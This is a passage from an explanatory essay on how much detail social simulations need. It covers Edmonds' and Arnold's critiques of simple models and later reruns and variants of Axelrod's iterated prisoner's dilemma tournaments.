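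Detailed models can also match the data for the wrong reasons. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through almost any ten observations, even if it has nothing to do with what produced them. *Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues, 2019) cites a reassessment of 40 economic models whose developers had claimed to predict a series of data. When new data from the same series arrived, 37 of the models failed completely. Many of the developers had held back some of their data as a test, but they could see those data too. Edmonds and colleagues presume that the developers adjusted their models until they passed the test, or published only the models that passed.

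KIDS offers some protection against this, because the modeller is supposed to set each number from evidence about that number rather than to improve the overall fit. For example, a modeller can use a survey to find out how often people use a washing machine, without looking at total demand. But KIDS doesn't offer this protection where evidence is missing. Users of the water model could choose how far households see and how many of them follow their neighbours, and these choices alone might produce a good fit.

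Edmonds replies that critics of detailed models consider only part of the modelling process. In the 2010 article, Edmonds divides the use of a model into three stages. The researcher first represents the real situation in the model, then works out what follows within the model, and finally applies the result to the real situation. Simplicity makes the second stage more reliable. But if it requires assumptions that hold nowhere, it weakens the other two stages, and the researcher gets a result that is secure within the model but doesn't apply to any particular real situation. Edmonds values simple models as "playthings with which to train our intuitions", but does not expect social science to advance mainly through them.

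### Simpler models of complicated models

A researcher who needs a complicated model can also try to understand it by using simpler ones. Edmonds (2023), in *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, argues that for some phenomena every adequate model may be too complex for anyone to understand completely. The common expectation that modellers should completely understand their own models assumes that there is always a "sweet spot", where a model is just simple enough to understand and still good enough to be informative. Edmonds considers this an incredibly strong assumption.

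With layers, the researcher keeps a detailed model close to the evidence and builds a simpler model of how the detailed one behaves. For the water model, the simpler layer might be an equation that predicts demand from the appliances people own. The researcher could compare its predictions with hundreds of runs of the detailed model to find the conditions in which it fails. If it failed only when most households followed their neighbours, the researcher would learn where social influence mattered. Environmental scientists already do something similar for practical reasons when they replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation called an emulator.

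A simple model is much easier to test against a simulation than against a society, because the researcher can rerun the simulation with one thing changed. But an equation that accurately describes the water model has all of the same mistakes, including any caused by letting households see only along rows and columns. Layering addresses the objection that nobody can understand a detailed model, but it doesn't show whether the detailed model is right.

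Axelrod wanted a minimal model before the detailed one in his work with Hamilton on the evolution of sex. Edmonds puts the detailed model first, so that the simple model leaves out only what has already proved unimportant in the detailed one.

### Does the right amount of detail depend on the purpose?

Many modellers now think the choice between KISS and KIDS depends on what the model is for. Edmonds and colleagues compare models to tools. A forester estimating timber production and an ecologist studying biodiversity would build different models of the same forest, and neither would be the single correct one. Edmonds and colleagues distinguish seven purposes, and only prediction also appears by name in Axelrod's list of seven.

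| Purpose | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Reliably anticipate data that the modeller does not yet know, accurately enough to be useful |
| Explanation | Show how particular mechanisms could have led to what people observed |
| Description | Represent what is important about a particular case |
| Theoretical exploration | Establish how a set of mechanisms behaves in general |
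| Illustration | Make an idea clear |
| Analogy | Provide an informal way of thinking about something |
| Social learning | Help a group of people develop a shared understanding |

Of the seven purposes, only the first three depend directly on evidence about the world. Edmonds and colleagues think these distinctions clarify the debate between KISS and KIDS. KISS suits illustration, which has to be simple enough for an audience to follow, and theoretical exploration, which requires many runs under many conditions. KIDS is the natural choice for describing a particular case. Axelrod attached a similar condition to his own advice, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears once both sides state their purpose.

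Axelrod and Edmonds still disagree about explanation. Axelrod hopes that one simple mechanism can help explain many different cases. In the 2010 article, Edmonds expects reliable social knowledge to be "context-specific, conditional and mundane", and to come from many complex models that each apply to a narrow range of cases. They ultimately disagree about how often a social mechanism operates in different places with the same effect, despite differences in local circumstances.

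A model's purpose can also change while its code stays the same. Axelrod's tournaments are theoretical exploration when he uses them to find out which strategies do well, an analogy when a reader applies them to a divorce, and part of an explanation when he uses them to account for cooperation in the Senate. Edmonds and colleagues insist that a modeller must justify each use separately. The scores from the second tournament are good evidence about which strategies do well in it, but they provide no evidence about how senators behave.

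Prediction does not necessarily require detail, although Axelrod thought it might need complicated assumptions. Edmonds and colleagues give the example of Nate Silver, an American forecaster who correctly called all 50 states in the 2012 presidential election. Silver keeps his models fairly simple and transparent, includes only structure that is reasonably certain, such as the electoral college, and relies on large amounts of data. The scientists who discovered the gas laws could also predict how a gas would expand long before anybody knew why.

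In other fields, very complicated models now make the best predictions. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) point out that scientists use simplicity as a rough sign of other qualities, including accurate prediction, ease of interpretation, usefulness for new research and economy, and conclude that complex models are sometimes essential to scientific progress. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is strong evidence against using simplicity as a sign of accuracy, but weaker evidence against KISS, because a biologist can know the predicted shape without knowing why the protein folds that way.

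Purpose is harder to use as a guide when a model has several. Edmonds and several co-authors (2024) describe policy projects in which different groups want different things from the same model, and call the results "chimaera" models. They think such mixtures are a likely side effect of these projects, and ask modellers to be open about the contradictions. Readers also cannot infer a model's purpose from how detailed it is. *An agent based model for domestic water management* combines submodels of urban change, water consumption and the spread of technology and opinions, which might suggest a forecast. But the model was intended mainly as a "tool to think with", much like Axelrod's far simpler models.

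### Using several patterns to decide

Ecologists have developed a more practical way of choosing how much detail to include in a model, called "pattern-oriented modelling". Volker Grimm and colleagues, who described it in *Science* in 2005, expected a model's usefulness to rise as modellers added detail and then fall once the model became too hard to understand and test. They named the most useful range of detail the Medawar zone, after the biologist Peter Medawar.

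To find this range, the modeller collects several patterns observed in the real system, preferably at different scales, and includes only the detail the model needs to be able to reproduce them all. For example, foresters knew that natural beech forests form a mosaic of patches at different stages of growth, and that each stage has its own arrangement of tall and short trees. A model of the mosaic alone could have ignored height, but to reproduce both patterns, the modellers had to divide the trees into height classes. Their model also correctly predicted features they had not used to build it, such as the distribution of very old, large trees.

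Matching several patterns is a much harder test than matching one. If an incorrect model has a one-in-five chance of matching each pattern by luck, it has only a one-in-625 chance of matching four unrelated patterns. Real patterns are seldom unrelated, so the true advantage is smaller, but it can be enough to choose between rules. Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey compared three accounts of how trout choose where to feed, using six patterns from real streams. Simulated fish that maximised growth or immediate survival failed to reproduce some of the patterns, while fish that maximised their chance of surviving and growing large enough to breed reproduced all six.

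The same method would test a model of cooperation against several patterns. Many strategies can produce a high level of cooperation, so a modeller could also check whether the model reproduces how individuals respond to an accidental defection, how their behaviour changes as a relationship nears its end, and how they differ from one another. Axelrod's model could reproduce the first two of these patterns only with additions such as errors and a known last round, and the modeller could then use the data to determine which additions were necessary.

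The 2016 review *Simple or complicated agent-based models?* also recommends pattern-oriented modelling, but warns against aiming for a middle level of complexity for its own sake. A model that mixes abstract and realistic parts can combine the disadvantages of both. If the households in a water model had realistic appliances but copied one another according to an arbitrary rule, readers might mistake its results for a forecast when they depended mainly on that rule. The review also notes that a model's behaviour does not become steadily more complex as its structure becomes more complicated. An extra rule can make the behaviour simpler, as when the arrival of power showers ended the cycle of copying in Barthélémy's simulation.

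### Are simple models more general?

Many ecologists have shared Axelrod's expectation that simpler models are more general. Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013) challenged it in *Do simple models lead to generality in ecology?* They accept that some simple models are general, but only those that incorporate a principle that holds widely, such as natural selection or the conservation of energy. They call most of the others demonstration models. These show at best that the principles in the model are sufficient to produce the phenomenon, and so provide only elements of a possible explanation.

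Leaving something out of a model is different from allowing it to vary. Players in Axelrod's basic model, for example, cannot learn about one another through gossip. If gossip makes no difference to the result, the model applies to places with or without it, and the omission has made the model more general without making it less accurate. If gossip does make a difference, the model applies only to places without it, and there may be very few of those. The simple model alone cannot show which is true, so its generality is a conjecture until someone adds gossip to it or compares real cases.

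Detailed models can also be general. In 1972 Daniel Botkin and colleagues published a simulation of a New Hampshire forest that followed the growth and death of every tree on a small plot. The model contains far more detail than Axelrod's or Schelling's, but ecologists have since adapted its design to forests in many parts of the world, mostly by supplying the characteristics of the local species. The design transfers well because trees compete for light almost everywhere.

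That success also supports part of Axelrod's case, since ecologists recognised a common process in very different forests. But they established this by fitting the model to each forest separately, and they needed local data each time, much as Axelrod and Bennett's model of alliances required new measures for each case.

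## The case that an untested model explains nothing

Edmonds and Moss wanted modellers to start from evidence. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold argues that a simulation, however simple or detailed, explains nothing until someone shows that it fits a real case. In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) recalls running a series of simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for his doctorate and publishing them in a 2008 book, *Explaining Altruism*, in which he also criticised the method. In some runs, unconditional cooperators survived because strategies like Tit for Tat eliminated the defectors first. He called this "slip stream altruism", and later cited it as an example of a catchy name making a trivial result seem important.

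### What a simulation needs in order to explain

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Arnold (2006) begins with a case in which a simulation would explain something. Suppose Tit for Tat does best among real players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If it also wins a simulation under exactly the same conditions, the simulation can explain its real success. But the two results might agree by accident, so Arnold sets out requirements for ruling this out.

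The first requirement, adequacy, is that the simulation must represent every factor that causally affects the real process, or at least every known one. Matching past data is not enough, since a wrong model can do that too.

The second is stability, which means that the simulation's results must stay the same across the range of error in measuring its inputs. Suppose a model predicts cooperation if a certain payoff is above 3.2 and defection if it is below, and researchers know only that the payoff is between 3 and 3.5. If people then cooperate, nobody can tell whether they did so because of the payoff, as the model predicts, or in spite of it. In Arnold's view, a simulation that lacks adequacy does not explain, and people cannot know whether one that lacks stability does.

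Arnold adds that the results must include the features people want explained. A game between two states might correctly predict that they will stop cooperating without indicating whether they will go to war or just break off diplomatic relations, and he compares such a prediction to a horoscope.

Adding factors can make a model more adequate, but each one is another input to measure and often makes the results less stable. Arnold knows of no general solution, and concludes that many social questions are unsuitable for formal models.

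Arnold thinks Axelrod's simulations fail on both counts. For example, he finds nine causes in the sociologist Tony Ashworth's account of the First World War trench truces, and the game represents at most one of them. To test stability, he ran an ecological simulation with seven strategies. With Axelrod's payoffs, Tit for Tat led after 50 generations with 38 percent of the population. When he raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5, unconditional cooperation led instead, also with 38 percent. One reason is that the seven included Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens by defecting. Tit for Tat gets into alternating retaliation with it and averages 2.5 points a round, whatever the reward for mutual cooperation. An unconditional cooperator loses the first round but collects the full reward in every round after that.

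No biologist can measure what grooming adds to an ape's reproductive success accurately enough to tell 3 from 3.5. Both winners cooperate, so the test counts more against the claim that Tit for Tat wins than against the claim that cooperation can win. Axelrod's theorem on collective stability also still holds. Raising the reward to 3.5 lowers the w that Tit for Tat needs to be collectively stable from two-thirds to about 0.43, so two-thirds is enough whichever reward is correct. Arnold accepts this theorem as an exception to his criticism. Another of his tests is more damaging to the claim that cooperation can win. Tit for Tat won in a population of ten strategies, but constant defection won when he added a version of Downing's program.

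### Possible in a program and possible in the world

Axelrod ran simulations and drew general lessons from the results. Arnold objects that this kind of induction does not work. A doctor who tries a drug on a thousand patients can generalise to similar patients, but a thousand runs of a program provide information only about the settings the modeller chose. Other modellers have found settings that contradict nearly all of Axelrod's lessons.

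Rudolf Schüßler's 1990 model contradicts the lesson that cooperators must be able to punish a partner in later rounds. His players can leave at any time, so a defector can exploit one partner and move on to another. Cooperators can still do better because they stay with one another, so most of the players looking for new partners are defectors.

Suppose 80 of 100 players are cooperators, and chance ends 5 percent of their partnerships each round. The 20 defectors need a new partner every round. Only about 11 cooperators are looking for one at any time, so a defector meets a cooperator 37 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if everyone changed partners every round. With Axelrod's payoffs, defectors average about 2.5 points a round and cooperators about 2.7. But if chance ended 20 percent of partnerships instead, defectors would average 3.3 and cooperators 2.6.

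Schüßler directed his model against sociologists in the tradition of Émile Durkheim, who held that self-interested people cannot sustain cooperation without social bonds. Arnold replies that the sociologists were writing about human beings, with human psychology, not about every agent a programmer can describe. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible too, since its description contains no contradiction, but the laws of nature rule it out. In Arnold's view, Axelrod-style simulations prove only that an outcome is logically possible in this sense.

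He allows that such a proof can be useful under any of three conditions.

| Condition | Arnold's example | His objection to Axelrod's model |
|---|---|---|
| The result is unexpected | Edward Lorenz's finding that tiny changes at the start can completely alter the outcome of a calculation | The folk theorem had already shown that cooperation was possible |
| No good alternative explanation remains | Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance | Many other models could produce the same behaviour |
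| Researchers can identify the mechanism in a real case | Schelling's model of segregation | Nobody can measure the payoffs |

When Mendel crossed round peas with wrinkled ones, all the offspring were round, but about a quarter of the next generation were wrinkled. He proposed that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one at random, and that a pea is wrinkled only if both its copies are the wrinkled kind. Two parents with one copy of each kind would then produce wrinkled peas a quarter of the time. Mendel could not observe the factors, but no rival theory accounted for the proportions as simply.

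Arnold's first objection to Axelrod dismisses his result too quickly. The folk theorem established that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it did not show that a small group of reciprocators could spread through a population of defectors. Robert Trivers had described reciprocal altruism in 1971, which makes Axelrod's result less novel but not worthless. The objection is much stronger against the dozens of later variants of his model.

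### Why Schelling's model is different

Arnold (2014), in *What's wrong with social simulations?*, exempts Schelling's model because researchers can test its main assumption by asking residents how many neighbours of another group they would accept before moving. Arnold also considers the model stable, since segregation appears across a wide range of thresholds and on boards of different shapes.

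Schelling's assumption may well be false. Arnold cites research suggesting that residents react to how they expect a neighbourhood to change rather than to its present mix. He still considers the model useful because evidence could show the assumption to be false. He also thinks the model could help policymakers anticipate that neighbourhoods might stay segregated even after racism and economic inequality decline.

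The contrast with Axelrod is smaller than Arnold suggests. On Schelling's board, segregation was only slight when a third of a counter's neighbours had to be like it instead of half, so a survey would have to distinguish between people with those two preferences. Doing so would still be far easier than measuring an ape's reproductive success.

Arnold also rejects Axelrod's comparison of the prisoner's dilemma to *E. coli*. Findings about *E. coli* often apply to other bacteria because they resemble it in important respects, but a result from one version of the repeated game may not hold even in another version. This is a good reason not to apply results from the game to legislatures or animals without further evidence, though it does not affect Axelrod's point that many disciplines could study the same game. Arnold thinks the game's popularity did harm, because modellers based their next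 projects on earlier models and paid little attention to what field researchers could use.

### The usual defences

Modellers often reply that all models simplify, and that a map as detailed as the landscape would be useless. Arnold agrees, but argues that simplification must have a limit, or any model could represent anything. He would let modellers omit whatever could not change the answer to their question. He would also let a model cover only some of the causes, provided that researchers can distinguish their effects from those of the others. Arnold's answer succeeds, because knowing that all maps simplify does not help a cyclist choose one. A road map without hills may suit a driver but mislead a cyclist.

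Another defence is that theorists can leave testing to others, but Arnold replies that they still have to consider what others can test. Mathematicians' work often turns out to be useful later, but he considers it a poor strategy to count on such luck. He also cites a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles that presented agent-based models between 1998 and 2008. In 65 percent of them, the researchers had not fully checked both the model's mechanism and its results against the real system. Only 44 articles told readers where to get the model.

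The survey does not refute the defence, because a theorist who left the testing to others would be counted as not having tested the model. Arnold's better evidence is that biologists who tried to apply the repeated game could seldom measure its payoffs, yet modellers kept publishing versions that required them. Theorists can reasonably work ahead of measurement for a while, but this is harder to excuse after thirty years.

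Epstein offered a different defence in a 2008 lecture, arguing that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, and that writing it down exposes its assumptions. Arnold answers that people can say things they cannot program, and that historians test explanations without programs. Programming also forces modellers to specify details that nobody knows. These are good replies to the idea that every explanation needs a formal model. But people often make mistakes when they reason from individual choices to a large-scale result, and a model such as Schelling's board can correct them.

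### Is adequacy too much to ask?

In a review of *Explaining Altruism*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman objects that the adequacy requirement would rule out accepted explanations throughout science. Physicists use frictionless planes, and biologists assume that populations mix at random. Zollman argues that modellers leave out known causes on purpose, to study the influence of a few others in isolation.

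The frictionless plane shows both that Zollman is right and what Axelrod's model lacks. A block on a 30-degree slope would accelerate at 4.9 metres per second squared without friction and at about 4.1 with a friction coefficient of 0.1, so gravity and the slope explain most of the motion. With a coefficient of 0.6, a block at rest would not move. Physicists can measure friction and calculate its effect, so they know when they can ignore it, but nobody can calculate how much loyalty to comrades or fear of officers would change the outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

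If a model must include every known cause to explain something, it would stop explaining as soon as somebody discovered a new cause, even one that made almost no difference. A better standard would require evidence that the modelled cause was present and made a difference, and that the omitted causes did not cancel it. Arnold comes close to this when he accepts partial explanations whose causes researchers can identify separately. By this weaker standard, Axelrod's model could help explain a real case, but somebody would still have to supply the evidence.

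Zollman also defends unstable results. Altruism often fails to appear, for example among city drivers at rush hour, so a model in which it nearly always evolved would be suspect. This is a good reply to the complaint that different simulations disagree, but researchers still need to measure the inputs to know which simulation applies to rush-hour traffic.

His most effective point is that Arnold himself lists proving that something is possible and searching for potential causes among the uses of simulation. A model that does one of these has not failed just because it doesn't explain a real case.

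### What a possible explanation achieves

Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, uses the notions of possibility and actuality to separate what philosophers call "how-possibly" explanations from "how-actually" explanations. Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that a toy model can accurately represent both a phenomenon and a proposed cause and still only possibly explain the phenomenon. For example, a city might be segregated, and its residents might have exactly the preferences in Schelling's model, but the law might have separated them before those preferences had any effect.

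Verreault-Julien (2019) holds in *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation* that models of this kind can provide understanding even though they do not explain in the strict sense. One way is by refuting a claim that something is impossible, such as Hobbes's claim about cooperation without a central authority.

Arnold's perpetual motion machine shows a limit of such refutations. A drawing of a machine without friction does not refute a physicist, because the physicist never granted that friction could be absent. Similarly, Axelrod's model counts against Hobbes only if Hobbes would grant its assumptions, including that people meet repeatedly and know how others treated them. He could hardly deny that this is true of neighbours in a small community. He could still reply that fear or pride would make them attack anyway, but that reply relies on a claim about human psychology that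 self-interest alone does not imply. Exposing this hidden premise improves our understanding, even though it does not explain why any particular community cooperates.

Fields (2018) defended the research more directly in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, presented at the 2018 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, arguing that Arnold's standards are too stringent and that some modellers do use evidence. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, for example, drew on ethnography, biology and psychological experiments for their models of strong reciprocity, in which people punish defectors even when doing so harms themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole field, but it does not supply the missing evidence for Axelrod's tournaments. Arnold had already acknowledged that newer models of reciprocity were fairly well connected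 to laboratory experiments, though not to field research.

Fields also proposed a modified version of Arnold's criticism. Agents in these models can already cooperate or defect, so the models can show how cooperation persists or fails but reveal little about how agents become cooperators. Fields suggested including the agents' physical characteristics and surroundings in the models. The criticism applies even to Axelrod's genetic algorithm, in which players with random starting strategies could already remember three rounds and choose between the two moves. The runs could show reciprocity spreading among these players, but not how creatures with such memory came to exist.

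## Does Tit for Tat's success depend on the rivals and the rules?

Anyone can test a computer tournament without evidence about real people by rerunning it and then changing one thing at a time. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, published in October 2025 by Vincent Knight, Owen Campbell and three colleagues, was the first systematic attempt to do this for that tournament. Tit for Tat won the rerun, but it lost when they added errors or many newer strategies. Other researchers had already found that it could lose if the format or scoring changed.

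### Running the original programs again

When Knight asked Axelrod about the original code, Axelrod no longer had the programs from the first tournament. A university website still held all 63 Fortran programs from the second tournament, but not the final version of the software that ran them against one another. Knight's team wrote new software to play the games, and changed the programs only as much as a modern compiler required. They did not have to rebuild any strategy from a written description, and for several strategies no description survives except the code.

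Axelrod's article listed only four of the five game lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. But it gave the average as 151, so the five games must have totalled 755 rounds and the missing one lasted 156.

Some of the programs make random choices, so the scores vary from run to run. Axelrod reported a single run, but Knight's team made 25,000, and Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of them. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in Axelrod's run, won about 31 percent. Seven others won at least once, including Harrington's, which was not nice. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's run, but the chance of a different winner was more than one in three.

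Borufsen's program usually plays like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it calculates how often its opponent has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the opponent appears to be random or mostly hostile. If the program had won in 1980, Axelrod would have had a much harder time recommending simplicity.

Forty of the 63 programs finished in a different place from the one Axelrod reported, usually one to three places away. Near the top, Danny Champion's program moved the most, falling from second to 12th. A bug kept it from resetting its count of an opponent's cooperative moves, so when the team ran many games in succession, the count could carry over from one game to the next. An uncooperative opponent could then look more cooperative than it was, and Champion's program would retaliate less. The team corrected the bug, but nobody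 knows whether it affected the original result. If Axelrod's software ran each game separately, the count would have started at zero anyway.

Knight had less success reproducing the first tournament. In *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on the blog Un peu de math, Knight used versions of the programs that volunteers had written from Axelrod's published descriptions. Over 500 runs, an entry by Bernard Grofman came first and Tit for Tat came eighth, though the top eight had similar scores. This does not refute Axelrod's result, because some of the descriptions were too vague to establish exactly what a program did, even though the programs were short.

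### A field that favoured reciprocity

In the reruns of the second tournament, the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time on average. Only programs ranked in the bottom 14 percent cooperated less than half the time, and the top programs cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Knowing the result of the first tournament, many entrants had written programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it.

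Knight's team then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 other strategies from Axelrod-Python, a free software library for studying the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and added every possible combination of one, two, three or four of them to the original field. This made almost 79 million tournaments.

| Strategies added | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by Borufsen's program | Won by an added strategy |
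|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 63 percent from the reruns, because the team averaged each pair's scores over 250 repetitions, which removed most of the luck. Tit for Tat was hard to beat because the original entries still made up nearly all of the field, and it had averaged 2.878 points a round against them, compared with 2.861 for Borufsen's program. Over 63 opponents, that difference adds up to slightly more than one point a round. A single newcomer could reverse the order only if Borufsen's program scored at least that much more against it than Tit for Tat did.

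Writing about the study in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight takes Tit for Tat's many wins as evidence that its rivals suited it unusually well, and concludes that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake".

### One mistake and its consequences

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. Real players sometimes do, or they misunderstand each other, and a single mistake can end steady cooperation between two Tit for Tat players.

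| Round | Player A | Player B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, player B copies A's mistaken defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

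The next mistake may make things better or worse. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates by accident, steady cooperation returns. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until another mistake, earning only 1 point each per round. In a very long game, two Tit for Tat players spend about a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose at random. This is true however rare the mistakes are, because the effects of each mistake last longer when mistakes are rarer.

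A strategy called generous Tit for Tat solves much of this problem by sometimes cooperating after the opponent defects. Suppose both players use it and forgive each defection with a probability of one-third. If A defects by mistake, there is a one-third chance that B cooperates and the dispute ends at once. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of forgiving in the next round. On average, the players retaliate twice before cooperation resumes.

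Other players can exploit generosity. Suppose generous Tit for Tat forgives a proportion g of defections, and an opponent alternates between defecting and cooperating. The opponent earns 5 points by defecting, then cooperates and earns 3 points if generous Tit for Tat forgives, or nothing if it retaliates. The opponent averages (5 + 3g)/2 points per round, which is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation if g is above one-third. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player in a long game can therefore forgive up to a third of defections without making this kind of exploitation profitable.

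Hoffmann reports that Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misunderstand the other's move, and that Tit for Tat still won despite some back-and-forth retaliation. But when Knight's team gave every move in the second tournament a 1 percent chance of being reversed, Tit for Tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent. The team points out that this test is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

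Generosity can also help when no one makes errors, because some opponents occasionally defect on purpose. For their paper *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2012) ran a small tournament that included several of the zero-determinant strategies Press and Dyson had discovered. A generous one, ZDGTFT-2, won. When it cooperates and its opponent defects, it cooperates again in the next round one time in eight, on average. In a long game, its average score falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its opponent's.

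When Knight's team added all of Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second field, ZDGTFT-2 won again. Borufsen's program came second, generous Tit for Tat third and Tit for Tat fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. In this field, conceding a little worked better than demanding more than an equal share.

### The format and the scoring

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, changed the rules instead of the players. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) Using the published scores from the first tournament, they divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and had the group winners meet in a final. They calculated the result for all 756,756 possible divisions.

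Tit for Tat reached the final in 42 percent of these tournaments, more often than any other program, but it won only 11 percent. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 percent and one by Stein and Rapoport won 25 percent. Both cooperate with nice opponents until the last two rounds and then defect.

The margins were often tiny. In the final, each program also plays a copy of itself. If the finalists are Tit for Tat, Nydegger's program and Stein and Rapoport's program, Tit for Tat scores 600 against itself, 600 against Nydegger's program and 595 against Stein and Rapoport's, for a total of 1,795. Stein and Rapoport's program scores 600, 600 and 596, and wins by one point. In the original format, these differences mattered less than the hundreds of points Tit for Tat gained by getting Downing's program to cooperate again, but Downing's program seldom reached the final.

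The new format shows that Tit for Tat's first victory was fragile, but the programs that replaced it were hardly more aggressive. They cooperated with nice opponents in 198 of the 200 rounds. Their advantage depended on knowing when the game would end, and entrants in the second tournament did not know that. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent of the two-stage tournaments.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents each outscored, instead of by total points. Tit for Tat came last, because it can never outscore an opponent. A program by Scott Feld outscored 12 opponents but had come 11th on points. Across all 15 programs, the two rankings were essentially unrelated. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, those that outscored more opponents tended to have lower point totals.

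This criticism is weaker than the one about format. The payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so a player who mainly wants to beat the other one is playing a different game. If only wins counted, constant defection would be ideal, since no opponent can outscore it, and there would be no dilemma to study.

The size of the payoffs matters too. Rapoport and colleagues suggest a game in which players each gain 1 point for mutual cooperation and lose 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gains 200 and the victim loses 200. The game satisfies both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, but one unanswered defection would cancel a player's earnings from 200 rounds of cooperation. They suspect that Tit for Tat would no longer win, though they did not run the tournament. They cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

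The result of the 2004 tournament also depended on a rule. The organisers wanted to compare strategies for individuals, but they allowed people to submit more than one program. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and colluded to raise the score of one member. Three of the team's programs took the top places.

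### Training a program to win

Axelrod's genetic algorithm found strategies that outscored Tit for Tat against eight chosen opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used a similar method with more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod-Python library. In most cases they began with 40 candidates and scored each against the opponents. They kept the best ten, produced new candidates by mutation and crossover, and repeated this for up to 500 generations.

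The candidates took several forms, including small neural networks and finite automata. The most successful was a 64-entry table that gave a move for every combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It was about the same size as the strategies in Axelrod's experiment, but it could use the opponent's opening moves throughout the game.

Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first 11 places in the overall ranking, and Tit for Tat never won a run. The best strategies did not defect first. They cooperated with one another, retaliated quickly against the weaker strategies that defected, and exploited some of them. They outscored only about a quarter to a third of their opponents, while constant defection outscored more than 90 percent but did not come near the top on points.

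One of the trained strategies was almost as simple as Tit for Tat. It remembers only the previous round, always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and forgives about half of the defections it suffers. If it alone defected in the previous round, it defects again, so it keeps exploiting an opponent who does not respond. It came tenth, which suggests that training mattered at least as much as a long memory.

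The trained strategies had an advantage, however, because they competed mostly against the opponents they had trained on. Tit for Tat was written without knowledge of any of those opponents. A fairer comparison would use opponents that are new to both, though nobody has an obviously representative set.

Knight's team combined the library with Axelrod's original programs to make a field of 272. Eleven of the top 16 strategies were trained. The best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, which came 16th, ahead of Tit for Tat. The best original entry came fifth when 1 percent of moves were errors, and the best original entry came third when 5 percent were. Some of the 1980 programs were apparently too elaborate for such a cooperative tournament but well suited to a harder one.

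Strategies designed by people could still do well when moves were subject to error. DBS, a hand-written program, won Harper and colleagues' tournament with a 5 percent error rate. It builds a model of its opponent to help distinguish accidents from deliberate defections. It needed about six times as much computing time as one of its trained rivals, and it did not win at a 1 percent error rate, at least with its usual settings.

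Success in a tournament is also different from success in an evolving population. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, put pairs of strategies into populations of up to 14 players, where higher scores gave a player a better chance of reproducing. Strategies that were good at invading were generally nice and retaliated when others defected. Those best at resisting invasion used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise one another. One trained strategy opens by cooperating twice and then defecting, and afterwards cooperates only with opponents who did the same. The researchers had not programmed this behaviour. It emerged when they selected strategies only for their ability to take over a population, because cooperating exclusively helped strategies do so.

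### New advice for players

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments for *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, the largest study of what winners have in common. Each tournament used a random selection from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had a fixed length and no errors, like Axelrod's first, and others had errors, an uncertain ending or both. No strategy did well under all these conditions. Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking in the tournaments most like Axelrod's.

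The results led them to revise Axelrod's advice.

| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Be nice | Be nice if there are no errors or the games are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short games and be generous where there are errors |
| Do not be too clever | It is fine to be clever |
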